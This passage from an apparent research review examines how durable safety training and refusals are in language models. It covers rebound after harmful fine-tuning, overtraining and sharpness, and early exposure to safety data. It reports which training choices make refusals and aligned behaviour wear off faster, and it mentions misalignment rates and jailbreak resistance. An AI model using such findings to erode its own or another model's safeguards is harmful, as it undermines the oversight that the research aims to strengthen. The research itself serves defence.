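Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and always begins those answers with the same word, while its unsafe answers have ten equally likely first words. Then R = −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the safe answers also had ten equally likely first words, R would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The pressure to become less safe is therefore about eleven times as strong when the safe answers all begin with the same word. R becomes positive when unsafe answers dominate, which is why misalignment rebounds too.

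Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on the same harmful prompts with four kinds of safe reply: a single refusal sentence used throughout, ten such sentences, ordinary safe replies from another model, and those same replies rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. The models started with equal safety scores, but those trained on less varied replies lost their safety faster when trained further, whether on unsafe answers or on the harmless Alpaca instructions. Developers could therefore make refusals last longer by varying them, even without adding more prompts. This also suggests why the number of examples alone predicts durability poorly, since repeating one refusal teaches a narrower habit than training on the same number of different refusals.

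The researchers then tested whether safe behavior returns after later training has removed it, which the comparison of facts with refusals needs to take into account. They trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe ones until the safety score was within half a percentage point of where it began. When they trained the models on safe answers again, those with a longer first stage recovered faster. All the models were about equally unsafe before this retraining, so some effect of the earlier training must have remained.

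The models' probabilities showed the traces. The table shows one of three runs with Gemma 2 2B, measured when the safety score had returned to its starting level. The last column converts the log-probability to a typical probability per token.

| Steps of safety training | Average log-probability of the safe answers, per token | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.376 | 25% |
| 128 | −1.152 | 32% |
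| 256 | −1.103 | 33% |
| 512 | −1.064 | 35% |
| 1,024 | −1.041 | 35% |

More training left a stronger trace, but most of the increase came in the first 128 steps. The other two runs showed the same pattern. For misalignment, the trace was always present but did not grow as steadily with more training.

More late training therefore did little to help safe conduct survive direct reversal, but it made that conduct easier to bring back. Relearning attacks show the same pattern with facts, which suggests that part of the difference between facts and refusals comes from testing them in different ways.

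The two studies are only partly comparable. Huang and colleagues retrained the models on the same kind of answers as before, so some of the speed may come from familiar wording. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by testing only on facts that the retraining left out. Huang and colleagues also used a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the safety runs, which tends to leave more of a network intact. Both stages were fine-tuning, so the experiment compares more late training with less and can't show how either would compare with pretraining.

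### When longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage

More training data does not always make what a model learns more durable. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where a model's abilities survived fine-tuning less well after longer pretraining. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. For each copy, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

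Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed roughly as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. This effect has been called catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens with the same fine-tuning and tests.

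The copies came from a single run in which the learning rate fell during training, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models trained on more tokens.

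At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighs the greater sensitivity, so the damaged model still improves. Past some point the sensitivity grows faster, and extra pretraining makes the damaged model worse. A simplified network shows how this can happen. It has two layers, no nonlinear steps, and d inputs and outputs, and it learns features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. When it learns feature n, its expected loss after noise changes by at least

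(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

where γ is the size of the noise and σₙ the strength of the feature. Learning the feature removes an error of σₙ², but noise can now damage the feature too, at a cost of 2dγ²σₙ. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5, so learning any feature weaker than 0.5 makes the network worse after noise.

The effect may appear only when a model is trained on very many tokens for its size. OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter by the end of pretraining, and a 30-million-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens had seen over 4,000. OLMo-7B had seen about 430, and Tice and colleagues' models about 80. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model falls between these two groups, at about 840.

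Springer and colleagues measured general abilities, so their results don't show what happens to a well-known fact or to a disposition from pretraining. The results still conflict with the simple claim that more training data makes a trait last longer, because these abilities had by far the most training data behind them. They may be consistent with the finding that facts repeated more often are harder to unlearn, since a longer training run adds examples of everything, including rare material that the model learns only weakly, rather than repeating one fact.

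Greater sensitivity to fine-tuning could also explain the TinyLlama result. Ji and colleagues found that late training wore off faster in copies with more pretraining, and took this as a stronger tendency to return to pretraining behaviour. But if longer pretraining makes all the weights more sensitive, the same negative examples will change the model more even without such a tendency. Fine-tuning the copies on something unrelated to either the positive or the negative examples could separate the two explanations. Elasticity predicts a return to the base model's score, while sensitivity alone predicts a larger change in no particular direction.

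### The learning rate and the shape of the loss

A later paper, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), suggests that these models may be sensitive because of their sharpness rather than the number of tokens they were trained on. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. In simple gradient descent, it tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate therefore allows a model to become sharper, and most developers lower it towards the end of pretraining.

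Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of their models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run and then at a falling one. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant period and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. When they fine-tuned copies of SmolLM3 saved at different points in training, forgetting also jumped at the point where the learning rate began to fall. If the number of training tokens had caused these increases, we would expect to see them during the constant period as well.

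The researchers say they can't claim a causal link, because they observed existing models and did not vary the learning rate schedule. The final learning rate also can't easily explain Springer and colleagues' results with small models, because it was zero in every run. But longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more training data from the effect of the learning rate either.

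Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, did vary the pretraining method. Some of them had worked on the earlier study of overtraining. They start from an approximation for small changes to a trained model:

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Forgetting quadruples if the distance doubles or if the curvature quadruples.

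Researchers pretrained some models of 20 to 150 million parameters in the usual way and others with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this algorithm finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then updates the model to do well even after that change. For 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on pretraining text by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only about 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining, though both models learned the code equally well. The ordinary models also became easier to damage as pretraining went on, while the others did not within the range tested. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decline in that rate also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model slightly worse.

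The pretraining data were the same size in each comparison, so the difference in durability came from the method. The new method also helps when used for only a small part of training. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter model that had ordinary pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, and used sharpness-aware training only for midtraining on 50 billion tokens, about 1% as much text. When the model was later fine-tuned on mathematics, it forgot 31% less of what it had learned in pretraining than it did after standard midtraining.

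None of the three studies tested refusals or other dispositions. If the same mechanism applies to dispositions, developers could protect those learned early by changing how they finish pretraining. It is less clear that this would help with dispositions taught after pretraining, because the fine-tuning that teaches them could make the model sharper again.

### Whether post-training is still brief

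The volume argument assumes that post-training uses much less text than pretraining. This is still broadly true of supervised fine-tuning. Even the 45.4 billion tokens used for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 are less than 1% of the text the model was trained on beforehand. Reinforcement learning is harder to compare, because the model generates most of its own training text and developers usually report computing time rather than token counts.

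*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, took 100,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. If compute stood in for data, k would be about 27, compared with 137 for the supervised fine-tuning of Tice and colleagues' models. The substitution is rough because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers, and a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries far less information than the text itself.

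Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may well grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of dividing a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning for chess models of 20 to 680 million parameters. As the total budget rose, matching the best models at solving a puzzle on the first attempt tended to require a larger share of reinforcement learning. For solving it at least once in 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Chess puzzles have a single correct answer that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning, so other skills may call for a different division.

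Spending a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning would not necessarily make refusals or honesty more durable. Most rewards for reasoning models depend on correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A long run of such training is unrelated to refusals and could weaken them, as later training on mathematics undid most of the refusals in Maini and colleagues' models. Total compute doesn't show how much of the reinforcement learning rewards refusals or honesty.

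Researchers also do not yet know whether reinforcement learning follows the same rules as supervised fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues left the question for future work, and Huang and colleagues' formula for the rebound applies only to supervised fine-tuning. A direct test would stop each model's supervised training at the same point, then reward the models for refusing harmful requests over runs of different lengths. Researchers could then fine-tune all the models on the same harmful examples and count how many it takes to stop the refusals and how many safe examples it takes to restore them. Performance in reinforcement learning tends to level off as compute grows, so the longer runs might add little to the refusal rate. If they still made refusals harder to remove or quicker to restore, the extra training would have strengthened the disposition in a way that the refusal rate does not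 measure.

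## The same data seen earlier or later

When experimenters move training on a trait from post-training to pretraining, they usually also give the model far more data on it. To test whether timing matters by itself, they have to use the same set of documents at each stage.

### Moving music text into pretraining

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models in three stages. They first pretrained the models on C4, a large collection of general web text. They then post-trained them on either MusicPile, a collection of text about music, or FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on something new, such as the chemistry texts in ChemPile, and checked how much of what the models learned in post-training remained. Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were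 pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. Others had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

Early exposure means mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining as well. The fraction mixed in, λ, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it, seen once). Even at λ = 1 this adds little, since the largest music dataset had 300 million tokens, about 3% of the smaller model's pretraining.

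The researchers compared two losses on music text that the models had not trained on:

L_im = L(θ_post; D_post)

L_ret = L(θ_ft; D_post)

The immediate loss L_im uses the weights straight after post-training, θ_post. The retained loss L_ret uses the weights after the final fine-tuning, θ_ft. Lower is better for both. D_post is the post-training domain, which here is music. By the measures set out at the start, this tests survival under unrelated fine-tuning.

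In one experiment, post-training repeated the music data for as long as further passes improved the model, up to 2 billion tokens. The immediate loss was then nearly the same at every value of λ. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models with more early exposure had clearly lower retained losses, with datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. The comparison was a fair test of durability because the models were about equally strong before fine-tuning, and testing them at that point would not have shown which would forget less.

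However, the models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total, by up to one extra pass through the data. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a fixed-budget version in which every model trained on each music document exactly once. With 300 million tokens of music and λ = 0.25, for example, a model trained on 75 million during pretraining and the other 225 million afterwards.

Moving music data into pretraining now raised the immediate loss, measured before the chemistry training, because less music was left for the stage devoted to it. But it lowered the retained loss, measured after the chemistry training. Having less to forget can't explain this, because the retained loss measures the final level of loss, not the change.

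It is less clear how much of the data should move. Feng and colleagues write that retention improves consistently as λ rises, but also that the best division of the data lies at neither extreme. If retention improves all the way, it is best at λ = 1, which is an extreme. Their only stated reason for the second claim is that the best λ was above zero, which does not rule out λ = 1. The two claims are compatible if the aim is to balance immediate and retained performance, but a developer who cared only about retention would then have no reason to keep any of the data for post-training.

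This is the clearest evidence so far that the amount of data isn't the only thing that affects what a model retains. All the models trained on the same music, and those that saw it most recently retained the least. The result covers only one subject, one later task and models far smaller than any assistant in use.

Researchers have also repeated small specialised datasets throughout the pretraining of one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. One model saw 300 million tokens of music about 33 times, and it still overfitted less when later fine-tuned on that music than a model that hadn't seen it before. With only 30 million tokens of music, so many repetitions did harm, and adding the music in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. These results suggest that the best time to introduce data depends on how much of it there is. The tests measured how well the models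 learned the subject and how much general knowledge they kept, but not how long they would retain what they learned about music while training on other data.

### Instruction data and larger models

How much a model forgets depends partly on how hard someone fine-tunes it. Gentle fine-tuning forgets little but also teaches little. Feng and colleagues therefore varied the settings of both later stages and looked at the best combinations of new learning and retention that each kind of pretraining allowed. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved these combinations in all four of the sequences they tried:

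- music, then chemistry;
- music, then instructions;
- instructions, then chemistry;
- instructions, then music.

So moving data earlier helped with instruction data as well as with a subject such as music. The training-history explanation predicts this for both, while the content explanation gives no reason to expect it for instruction data.

The result for instructions was less consistent in the larger models. At one billion parameters, early exposure to FLAN did not noticeably help the models retain it, though they did keep more of what they had learned from web text. When the researchers replaced FLAN with Tulu 3, a newer mixture that includes chat, code and safety examples, early exposure improved retention again.

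These losses also may not measure a disposition well. A low loss on FLAN means the model gives high probability to the reference answers, which requires both the habit of answering and the knowledge to answer correctly. The researchers used loss because models this small score close to chance on most tasks, but loss on a set of answers doesn't show whether the model would give those answers itself. They also ran the fixed-budget experiment only with music. There is no equivalent test with a fixed amount of data for refusals, honesty or any other clear disposition.

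The researchers looked for the same pattern in a full-sized model, OLMo 2 7B, where they could not control what pretraining had contained. They used the base model's loss on each of 50,000 Tulu 3 examples to estimate how familiar the example was before post-training. Then they fine-tuned the post-trained model on 52 million tokens of chemistry. It forgot the unfamiliar examples more. Even among examples it had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot the familiar ones only about a quarter as much.

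This is only a correlation, and a base model may predict some text well for reasons that also protect that text from being forgotten later, such as common wording. Still, matching examples by their loss after post-training makes the correlation more informative. If two examples have the same loss after post-training but one had a much higher loss before, more of the model's performance on that one came from post-training, and this later learning is what the model lost.

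### Why a little early data could be enough

It's odd that 3% of the pretraining text should affect what a model forgets two stages later. Feng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer linear network, whose output is W₁W₂x for an input x. Each training task is a set of features with target strengths, and learning a feature means bringing the network's own strength for it to the target. There are three kinds:

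- Invariant features have the same strength in all three tasks. General grammar would be an example.
- Inconsistent features occur in all three tasks but with different strengths, so a network that adjusts one to suit post-training fits the other tasks less well.
- Specialised features occur only in the post-training data.

The strength of a feature is the product of two weights, a in one layer and b in the other. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both are zero, neither can change, so a feature that is missing when post-training begins stays missing, however useful it would be.

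Pretraining begins with weights that are tiny but not zero, and it learns the strongest features first. Without early exposure, the specialised features never occur in the data, so the network has nothing to learn them from. If a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from the post-training task, a specialised feature with target strength β appears in the mixture with strength αβ. The network learns it in place of an inconsistent feature if

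αβ > (1 − α) · σ_pre + α · σ_post

where σ_pre and σ_post are the strengths of the inconsistent feature in the two tasks. Dividing by α gives

β > σ_post + σ_pre · (1 − α)/α

so a small α is enough if β is large or σ_pre is very small.

Suppose a network has one feature of each kind, and pretraining lasts long enough to learn two of them. The invariant feature has strength 10 in every stage. The inconsistent feature has strength 0.1 in pretraining, 1 in post-training and 0.1 in the final fine-tuning. The specialised feature has strength 3 in post-training.

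Without early exposure, pretraining learns the invariant and inconsistent features. With α = 5%, the inconsistent feature has strength 0.145 in the mixture and the specialised one has 0.15, so the network learns the specialised feature instead. At 4%, the strengths would be 0.136 and 0.12, and the network would still learn the inconsistent feature. The table gives the squared error on the post-training task if each later stage runs to completion.

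| | No early exposure | 5% early exposure |
|---|---|---|
| After post-training | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| After the final fine-tuning | 9.81 | 1.00 |

Without early exposure, post-training can raise only the inconsistent feature, from 0.1 to 1. This removes an error of 0.9², or 0.81, and leaves an error of 3², or 9, from the missing specialised feature. The final fine-tuning then moves the inconsistent feature back to 0.1, which undoes everything the network learned in post-training. With early exposure, post-training raises the specialised feature to 3. The final fine-tuning never activates that feature, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 3. The remaining error of 1 comes from the inconsistent feature, which this network never acquired.

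The formal version also requires β to be less than half of c, where c is a minimum for how far the inconsistent features differ between tasks. But the network learns the specialised feature only if β is greater than σ_post, which is greater than c, so the two conditions can't both hold. The argument doesn't need the upper limit on β, because its conclusion follows without it if post-training goes on long enough, and the example above leaves it out.

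A more serious problem is that the theory predicts a clear advantage for early exposure straight after post-training, which the experiments didn't show. Because β has to exceed σ_post, early exposure always gives a lower error at that point in the theory, 1 against 9 in the example, but the measured losses were almost identical. Real networks also rarely have a feature at exactly zero, so long post-training could presumably build some specialised features from very weak ones. The theory gives a plausible reason for better retention, but it doesn't describe the trained models closely.

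Under this explanation, whether a feature lasts depends on whether later training uses it, not on whether it serves a fact or a habit. Knowledge of music notation may have features that training on chemistry text doesn't use. A refusal probably has fewer such features, because almost any later fine-tuning on questions and answers trains the model on how to respond to a request. If so, the explanation predicts that refusals would gain less from early exposure than music did, even with the same data and timing.

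### Safety data with a delayed start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues varied when safety material entered pretraining. They used the rewritten texts, refusal dialogues, moral lessons and warning tags from Maini and colleagues' work. The models again had 1.7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 600 billion tokens. One model had the safety material from the beginning. For the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, two others trained only on web text rated as safe, then switched to the mixture with safety material. A fourth trained only on the web text rated as safe throughout.

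They tested the models with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, which discards continuations likely to lead to the warning tag. The table shows which starting point gave the safest answers.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreak strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

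The entry for ordinary sampling after mathematics bears most directly on durability. It is also the least certain, because the main discussion favours a start at 20%, while the chart caption describes starts at both 0% and 20% as beneficial.

Starting at 0% gave a model safety material earlier, but also more of it. The modified mixture covered all 600 billion tokens for that model, 480 billion for a start at 20%, and 240 billion for a start at 60%. With ordinary sampling, the model that started at 0% did not do best on every test, even before any post-training, so earlier and more can't both always be better. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, and they conclude that timing matters separately. The results rule out a simple rule that more is better, but they don't measure the effect of timing, because an early start could do some harm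 that the additional data partly makes up for.

The researchers suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety training can teach it more than shallow rules, but they did not test this. The delayed models were also first trained only on text rated as safe, which could have affected them as much as the delay did.

Early safety material did help the models distinguish safe from harmful text. Simple classifiers trained to make this distinction from the models' internal activations worked best on models that had started early, especially with the warning tag. SafeBeam depends on the same ability, because it relies on the model predicting the tag accurately. Recognising harmful text is closer to knowledge than declining to produce it, which is a disposition. In these models, the earliest start was best for recognition but not reliably best for behaviour under ordinary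 sampling.

Starting early did little harm elsewhere. The model that started at 0% had the highest average on seven tests of general ability, 37.2% compared with 36.1% for the one that never switched, and it refused harmless requests slightly less often.

### Good examples at the end of base training

Tice and colleagues also tested adding their documents about well-behaved AI at different points in training. They compared the model trained on such documents throughout with one trained on them only in midtraining, the last 9% of base training. A third model was trained on them in an extra stage after midtraining, which had 1 billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from repeated midtraining data. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on questions with matching documents. The prompt in the last column is again the one describing a "helpful, honest,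 and harmless" assistant.

| Good examples | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra final stage only | 500 million | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The researchers say that midtraining alone gives most of the benefit. With the system prompt, it gave about 80% of the improvement that came from including the documents throughout training, but without the prompt it gave only about half. The short final stage gave about 90% of the improvement even without the prompt. This is good news for developers, because adding a billion tokens to an existing base model costs far less than pretraining a new one.

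In the table, the base models did better the later they saw the documents, but the two models with late documents lost more of this benefit in post-training than the one that had them throughout. Without a system prompt, post-training raised the misalignment rate by 18 and 14 percentage points in the models with late documents, and by 4 points in the model with documents throughout. This resembles the music experiment, where late training gave better immediate results but early training was retained better. However, the model with documents throughout had trained on about eleven times as many of them, so the amount of training could explain its stability.

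Only the two late versions used the same 500 million tokens, so only their comparison holds the data fixed. Of the two, the later insertion lasted better. A parallel set of models, pretrained on text with most discussion of AI removed, gave a similar result without the system prompt (12% for the final stage and 20% for midtraining). With the prompt, those two models were level.

The results for documents about badly behaved AI fit even less well with the idea that traits learned early last longer. As described earlier, the model that had these documents throughout training ended post-training at 27%, below the ordinary model's 35%. Post-training lowered the rate from 67% to 45% when the documents came only in midtraining, and from 74% to 46% when they came only in the final stage. The documents left the model worse than the ordinary one only when they were introduced late, even though there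 were many more of them when they were introduced early.

Each of these models came from one training run, so a difference of a few points between insertion times could be chance. The gap between early and late bad examples is large enough to be harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that what a model learns from early examples depends on what it learns afterwards.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) started even earlier, training some models from the first token on text meant to give them a particular character. Their advantage on tests of values hardly changed as the share of post-training data about safety went from none to 60%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose with that share, though most of the gain came from the first 5%. Further training on chemistry text weakened the values of every model, but those given the character text from the first token kept their lead. It also reduced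 resistance to jailbreaks, whichever method had been used.

A model can keep its lead in a trait without losing the trait more slowly, as the dispute over Maini and colleagues' figures showed. Both traits here are dispositions, and the same chemistry training weakened both, but starting early preserved an advantage in one and could not stop the decline of the other. Mixing 5% safety data into the chemistry training restored both traits in all the models, which starting early had not done.

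*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that safety data in midtraining makes a model less dependent on safety data in fine-tuning. As the researchers reduced the share of safety data in fine-tuning, models without this midtraining became less safe, while the safety of those with it stayed stable. The midtrained models had seen safety data that the others hadn't, so the result again supports teaching safety before post-training but doesn't show that the timing caused the difference.

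### What a change of stage changes

When researchers move data from post-training to pretraining, the model trains on the data earlier, mixed with general text, and at a different learning rate. In some pipelines the form of the loss also changes. Any of these differences could explain why the effects of early data last.

*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) isolates the effect of order better than the other experiments do. It describes pairs of fine-tuning runs that used the same examples, number of steps and random seed but took two sources of data in opposite orders. In one pair, training on the more helpful source last raised the score on the target task by 7.75 percentage points over a run with the two sources shuffled together. Order can therefore matter even when the data are identical. But this gain came from putting the useful data last, and the researchers measured it immediately,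 with no further training to test how long it would persist. The result matches the immediate losses in the music experiment but doesn't explain the retained losses.

Feng and colleagues mixed the early music data into web text, at a few per cent of the total, but trained on the late music data alone. A model that has to predict both at once can't improve on music by damaging what it needs for the web text, and this may push it to store the music separately. The linear theory relies on something similar, since its specialised features form alongside the general ones.

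Replaying web text during post-training partly tests whether dilution helps a model retain what it learns. At 135 million parameters, a 1% share of web text improved retention of the post-training material. At one billion parameters, even a 10% share made little difference. In the experiments that repeated small datasets, including 10% or 20% general text in the later stage also didn't make it as effective as early exposure. But other text made up at least 97% of the mix when the music data was seen early, so these results don't show that dilution is unimportant.

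Tice and colleagues' two late versions are some evidence against the idea that early data has a lasting effect because it is mixed with other data. Synthetic documents made up half of the final stage but only about 1% of midtraining, and the more concentrated documents had the more lasting effect. However, they were also more recent. A clearer test would train two models on the same music, one in a solid block near the start of pretraining and the other spread thinly over the last part. If the effect of the thinly spread music lasted longer despite coming later, mixing would explain the effect of early exposure, and developers could get most of the benefit without changing the early part of pretraining.

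Late stages often use lower learning rates, and the smaller updates could produce the shallow changes described earlier. In the one-billion-parameter models, the learning rate peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ in post-training. But Feng and colleagues tried post-training rates as high as 5 × 10⁻³ on the smaller models, and early exposure still gave better combinations of new learning and retention. Small late updates are therefore unlikely to fully explain the advantage of early exposure. The learning rate may matter more in the comparison of insertion points, because the extra final stage raised it back to the midtraining peak of 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and then lowered it to zero. The late documents therefore produced much larger updates than the same model would get in supervised fine-tuning, where the rate peaked at 8 × 10⁻⁵.

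Other features of the training method can make a trait last longer without changing when the data appears. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Feng and colleagues found that using it in post-training improved retention even in models with no early exposure, and that it worked best combined with early exposure. Watts and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training at the end of pretraining reduced what models forgot in fine-tuning and cut the damage from rounding the weights to four bits by 40%. Rounding involves no new data, so that second benefit must come from weights that tolerate small changes better. If the end of pretraining can have this effect on everything a model knows, some of the apparent advantage of early data may come from how the early stage ends.

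**The training objective** can't explain the results on music, safety text or AI documents, because the researchers moved the data only between stages that predict the next token. For the same reason, those results provide little evidence about dispositions that come from preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues list both as untested. A developer also can't simply run reinforcement learning at the start of pretraining, because a model has to produce sensible answers before anyone can reward the good ones.

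Researchers could, however, train a model by reinforcement learning to refuse harmful requests, then mix some of its high-reward answers into the pretraining of a new model. The new model would get less reinforcement learning, so that the total number of rewarded answers stayed the same. Fine-tuning both models on harmless data, and then on harmful examples, would show whether refusals gain from early exposure as knowledge of music did.
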